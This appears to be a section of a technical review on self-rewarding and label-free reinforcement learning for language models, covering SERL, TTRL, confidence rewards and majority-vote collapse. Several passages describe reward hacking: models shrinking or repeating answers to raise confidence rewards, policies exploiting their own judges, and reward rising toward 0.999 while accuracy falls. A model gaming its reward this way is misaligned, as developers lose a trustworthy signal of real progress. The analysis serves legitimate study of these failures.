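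Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, instead compare two signals within one model: the probability $Q$ that the model, when prompted as a judge, picks answer $y_1$ over $y_2$, and the preference $P$ implied by the DPO reward. In ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance.

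Their method trains the two signals to agree by minimising

$$\mathbb{1}[P>\tau]\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\bar P)+H(Q)\big)+\mathbb{1}[Q>\tau]\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\bar Q)+H(P)\big).$$

A bar marks a signal that the update treats as fixed, and $H$ is entropy, which is lower when a signal is more confident. Each half applies only if its fixed signal gives one of the two answers a probability above $\tau$, which the researchers set to 0.7. Suppose the DPO reward favours $y_1$ with probability 0.9, while the prompted judge favours $y_2$ with probability 0.6. Only the first signal is confident enough to be a target, so the update pulls the judge towards $y_1$. This makes the judge worse if $y_1$ is the worse answer.

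DPO then trains only on pairs where both signals choose the same winner. After three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. It reached 15.9% with an outside reward model as the judge, and ordinary self-rewarding left it almost unchanged at 10.7%. On the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, ordinary self-rewarding raised the unadjusted win rate from 16.1% to 28.4% as answers nearly doubled in length, but the adjusted rate rose only half a point, to 24.0%.

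On RewardBench, verdicts shared by both signals were more accurate than those of either signal alone, so agreement carried some information about correctness. For the instruction-tuned model, the accuracy of these shared verdicts rose from round to round, whereas in ordinary self-rewarding it fell. These accuracies were again measured on other models' answers rather than the model's own. The starting models had also trained on 2,000 examples of judging, so they already had some skill as judges before the consistency loss was applied.

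### Rewarding answers and verdicts together

The methods above collect preferences in rounds. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, reward the policy and the judge in the same update, using the policy's latest answers. The model writes four answers to a prompt, which form six pairs. It judges each pair four times, swapping the order of the answers for half of the verdicts. An answer's reward is the share of the 24 verdicts that it wins:

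$$R_{\text{answer}}(y)=\frac{\text{verdicts won by }y}{24}.$$

The full method counts a verdict only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and gives more credit when the winner is the shorter one. The judge's reward for a verdict that prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$R_{\text{judge}}=\mathrm{sign}\big(R_{\text{answer}}(y_w)-R_{\text{answer}}(y_l)\big).$$

A verdict earns 1 if its winner has the better overall record and −1 if its loser does. This uses more information than repeated votes on a single pair. If A usually beats C and D while B usually loses to them, a verdict for B over A is probably a mistake, and it earns −1. But if the judge usually prefers a flawed answer, a correct verdict against that answer also earns −1.

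Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 52.37% to 59.90% after SERL training. Without the judge's reward, it rose only to 54.50%, so training the judge for consistency seems to account for most of the gain. GPT-4o also preferred the trained model's summaries and stories to the original's, with win rates of about 62%. On the same AlpacaEval measure, Qwen3-8B scored 54.73% when trained with the older Meta-Rewarding method and 51.29% with ordinary self-rewarding. Ou and colleagues ran both methods without the labelled seed data they normally use. This makes the comparison even-handed but may put the older methods at a disadvantage, since the original self-rewarding loop barely worked without its judging examples.

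Two further ablations show which errors the consistency reward did not remove. Without swapping the order of the answers, the judge developed a preference for whichever came second, and the win rate dropped to 54.01%. Without the length rule, summaries grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,000 within a few iterations. The researchers knew about both biases in advance and added safeguards against them, but SERL has no comparable protection against biases nobody anticipated.

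### Majority vote and confidence as rewards

On questions with a short final answer, the model can learn from a majority vote among its own answers instead of written verdicts. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives answer $i$ the reward $r_i=\mathbb{1}[a_i=\hat a]$, where $a_i$ is the answer's final result and $\hat a$ is the most common result among 64 samples.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on test questions, using its own majority answers instead of the answer key, raised its accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Training on one benchmark also improved results on others, so the model did more than memorise its majority answers.

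Voting can help even a model that is right only 13% of the time, because the correct result can still be the most common one if the wrong answers are scattered. Even a wrong vote does limited harm when the winner has a small share of the answers. If the winning wrong result has 10% of the answers and the correct one has 5%, only those 15% get the wrong reward. The other 85% are wrong and correctly get zero.

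This may explain the weaker results on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where wrong answers can't vary as much. Changes there ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points across the six main models.

Other methods reward confidence directly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare several such rewards, including these two:

$$r(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big).$$

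The first reward is the probability of the whole answer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred have one of about 0.00003, so this reward favours short answers, and the model learned to write very short ones. The second reward is the negative of the average uncertainty per token. It favours predictable text, and the model learned to repeat itself. Majority vote and a related measure called self-certainty, which is higher when next-token predictions are further from uniform, deteriorated more slowly.

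### How agreement can rise while truth falls

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time, a popular wrong answer 50% of the time, and another wrong answer 20% of the time. With enough samples, the majority vote rewards the popular wrong answer. He and colleagues show that the best policy for this reward, under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2 in each round, the shares change as follows.

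| Round | Correct | Popular wrong result | Other wrong result | Average reward | Answers given the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 67% | 13% | 0.67 | 87% |
| 2 | 12% | 80% | 8% | 0.80 | 92% |
| 3 | 7% | 89% | 4% | 0.89 | 96% |

If the correct result had started at 50% and the popular wrong one at 30%, the average reward would have risen along exactly the same path, but accuracy would have gone from 50% to 89%.

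*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes voting errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong from those that occur by chance. More samples help only with chance errors. In an example where the most common answer is wrong, the correct answer would win 28% of the time with three votes and random tie-breaking, but far less often with 64 votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same growth in support for a popular wrong answer and corrects it with a tool that checks answers, which brings in outside information.

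He et al. also trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Its top answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training mostly increased the model's confidence in its existing top answer.

Tan and colleagues found a similar narrowing on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks.

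| Source of reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model's own verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Self-certainty | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Pooled votes of two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Majority voting made a single answer more likely to be right but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. On some problems, the model had presumably stopped giving a correct answer that it used to give occasionally.

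Tan and colleagues' method, RLER, trains two policies on different questions, scores answers by the pooled votes of both, and merges the policies at the end. When the pooled vote is less decisive, the reward gives more partial credit to minority answers. This makes a mistake that is common in only one policy less likely to get full credit, though a mistake that both policies share can still get it.

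### A guarantee of confidence

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why repeated self-rewarding succeeds. Their analysis rewards each answer with the log-probability the model assigns to it, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y|x)$, rather than with a written verdict. They justify this choice by citing experiments in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

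Let $y_T^*(x)$ be the answer that the model considers most likely after $T$ rounds, each with $n$ samples. Fu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)|x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the model fails to give its favourite answer a probability above $1-\delta$. $\kappa_0$ is the average of one over the starting probability of the model's favourite answer, so it measures how unsure the model is at the start. Its influence shrinks exponentially with more rounds because $q$ is less than 1. A separate result shows that a single round can fail often when $\kappa_0$ is large compared with $n$, so repetition helps an unsure model.

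The theorem has several assumptions:

- The set of models that training can reach includes the best policy for the objective.
- The parameter $\beta$ is at most about $1/\sqrt n$, which in the paper's training loss means a weak pull towards the previous model.
- On every prompt and in every round, the favourite answer has a probability of at least $c>0$.
- The log-probability of the favourite answer always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma>0$.

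None of them implies that the favourite answer is correct. In the three-answer example, one update with $\beta=1$ squares each probability and rescales the results, so the popular wrong answer rises from 50% to 66% and the correct one falls from 30% to 24%. The guarantee applies equally to this run and to one that converges on the correct answer. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds align the model with itself and not with an external preference, but they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem doesn't support that claim if the bias is already in the model's favourite answer.

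The third assumption also makes the bound weak for long answers. An answer of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about $10^{-23}$. Since $c$ can be no larger than that, the bound would need on the order of $10^{23}$ samples per round to be informative, ignoring constants. The bound is better suited to short answers, or to final results considered apart from the working.

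### Why more problems can cause collapse

He et al. found that majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on the answer key, then collapsed. Tuning the settings only delayed the collapse, which came after about 1,000 steps in the most stable run. With 128 or fewer training problems, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it consistently exploited the reward.

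They suggest that training on a few problems leads to local memorisation without changing the model's general behaviour much. In one test, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. Training reinforced those mistakes, yet accuracy on two other benchmarks improved. Training can make the model give its most common answer more often, which helps on problems where that answer is right, even if it is wrong on the training problems.

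Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a different explanation, in which the problems influence one another. In this simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of giving the first one are

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

The number $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, while all problems share $v$, which could stand for a general preference for some answer. The coupling strength $\lambda$ sets how much $v$ matters. With three votes per problem, the average push on a problem from its own vote is

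$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. This always favours the current majority. Adding the effect of the shared parameter gives

$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ the average push over all problems. If half the problems favour each answer, the pushes cancel and the shared term is zero. But random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance. While most problems are undecided, with $p$ between about 0.21 and 0.79, the imbalance grows. Once they are more decided, it shrinks.

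A larger $N$ slows the first term and leaves the second alone. Problems then stay undecided for longer, and the imbalance has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is now the size of the initial imbalance, $a$ the initial confidence in log-odds, and $F^*$ the push at the edge of the undecided range. Doubling the coupling cuts this number to about a quarter.

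In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. The initial majority was correct on 80% of the problems, but above the threshold every problem ended with the same answer, so accuracy fell to 50% while the average reward rose to 0.999. Accuracy can therefore collapse even when the initial majority is right on most problems, which can't happen if each problem trains in isolation.

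Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare sums of digits. A version built so that no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed, and adding such a parameter back made it collapse. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in that network. The theory was much less reliable at predicting which ordinary networks would collapse. One network predicted to be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, and the best predictor was no more accurate than always guessing "collapse".

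Rewarding a balanced mix of answers stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It had settled on a balanced pattern unrelated to the task, so a developer who monitored only the variety of answers would have missed the failure.

Ding did not test any pretrained language models. The theory fits He and colleagues' finding about the number of problems and the earlier run in which a model answered 0 to unrelated questions. But nobody has yet measured the coupling in a pretrained language model and used it to predict a collapse.

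### Where label-free gains have been shown

| Method | Starting score | Training length | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | 78% on GSM8K | Two rounds | Answer key |
| Agreement between internal rewards | 11% on AlpacaEval | Three rounds of 4,000 pairs | GPT-4 |
| SERL | 52% on AlpacaEval | Within 48 steps | Language models |
| TTRL | 13% on AIME 2024 | 80 passes over the test questions | Answer key |

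SERL trained for only 48 steps, far fewer than He and colleagues' most stable run completed before it collapsed. The comparison is loose because their study excluded general self-rewarding methods. Still, 48 steps are too few to show whether a judge rewarded for consistency would stay accurate over a thousand. TTRL trained for many passes, but on very few questions, the setting in which majority voting has been most stable.

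The starting scores vary so widely that no single minimum accuracy seems to separate success from failure. The choice of model matters a lot. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, and Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200. When Qwen2.5-1.5B had first been trained on worked solutions, more than 80% of its rewards stayed accurate throughout. RLER may also tolerate more data, since its accuracy kept improving as Tan and colleagues increased the training set from 8,000 to about a million unlabelled samples.

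The clearest evidence of real gains comes from answer keys. The table's evidence for open-ended answers comes from language models, which may share the trained judge's biases. Length-adjusted scores address one of these biases. Ou and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave similar verdicts, but two models from the same company could easily share other biases.

Written self-judging can also work on a task with exact answers. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, and the researchers tracked the true results separately. Around step 200, the judge became less accurate as the policy began to exploit it, but its accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. Qwen3-1.7B rose from above 60% to above 80%, while its base version succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

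In Tan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training a model on its own verdicts cut its accuracy on competition mathematics almost in half. The experiments used different models and prompts, but their solutions also differed in how hard they were to judge. Checking a Countdown solution takes a few lines of arithmetic, even when finding it took a long search. Checking a competition solution can be nearly as hard as solving the problem, so a model that can't solve the problem may not notice that its answer is wrong.
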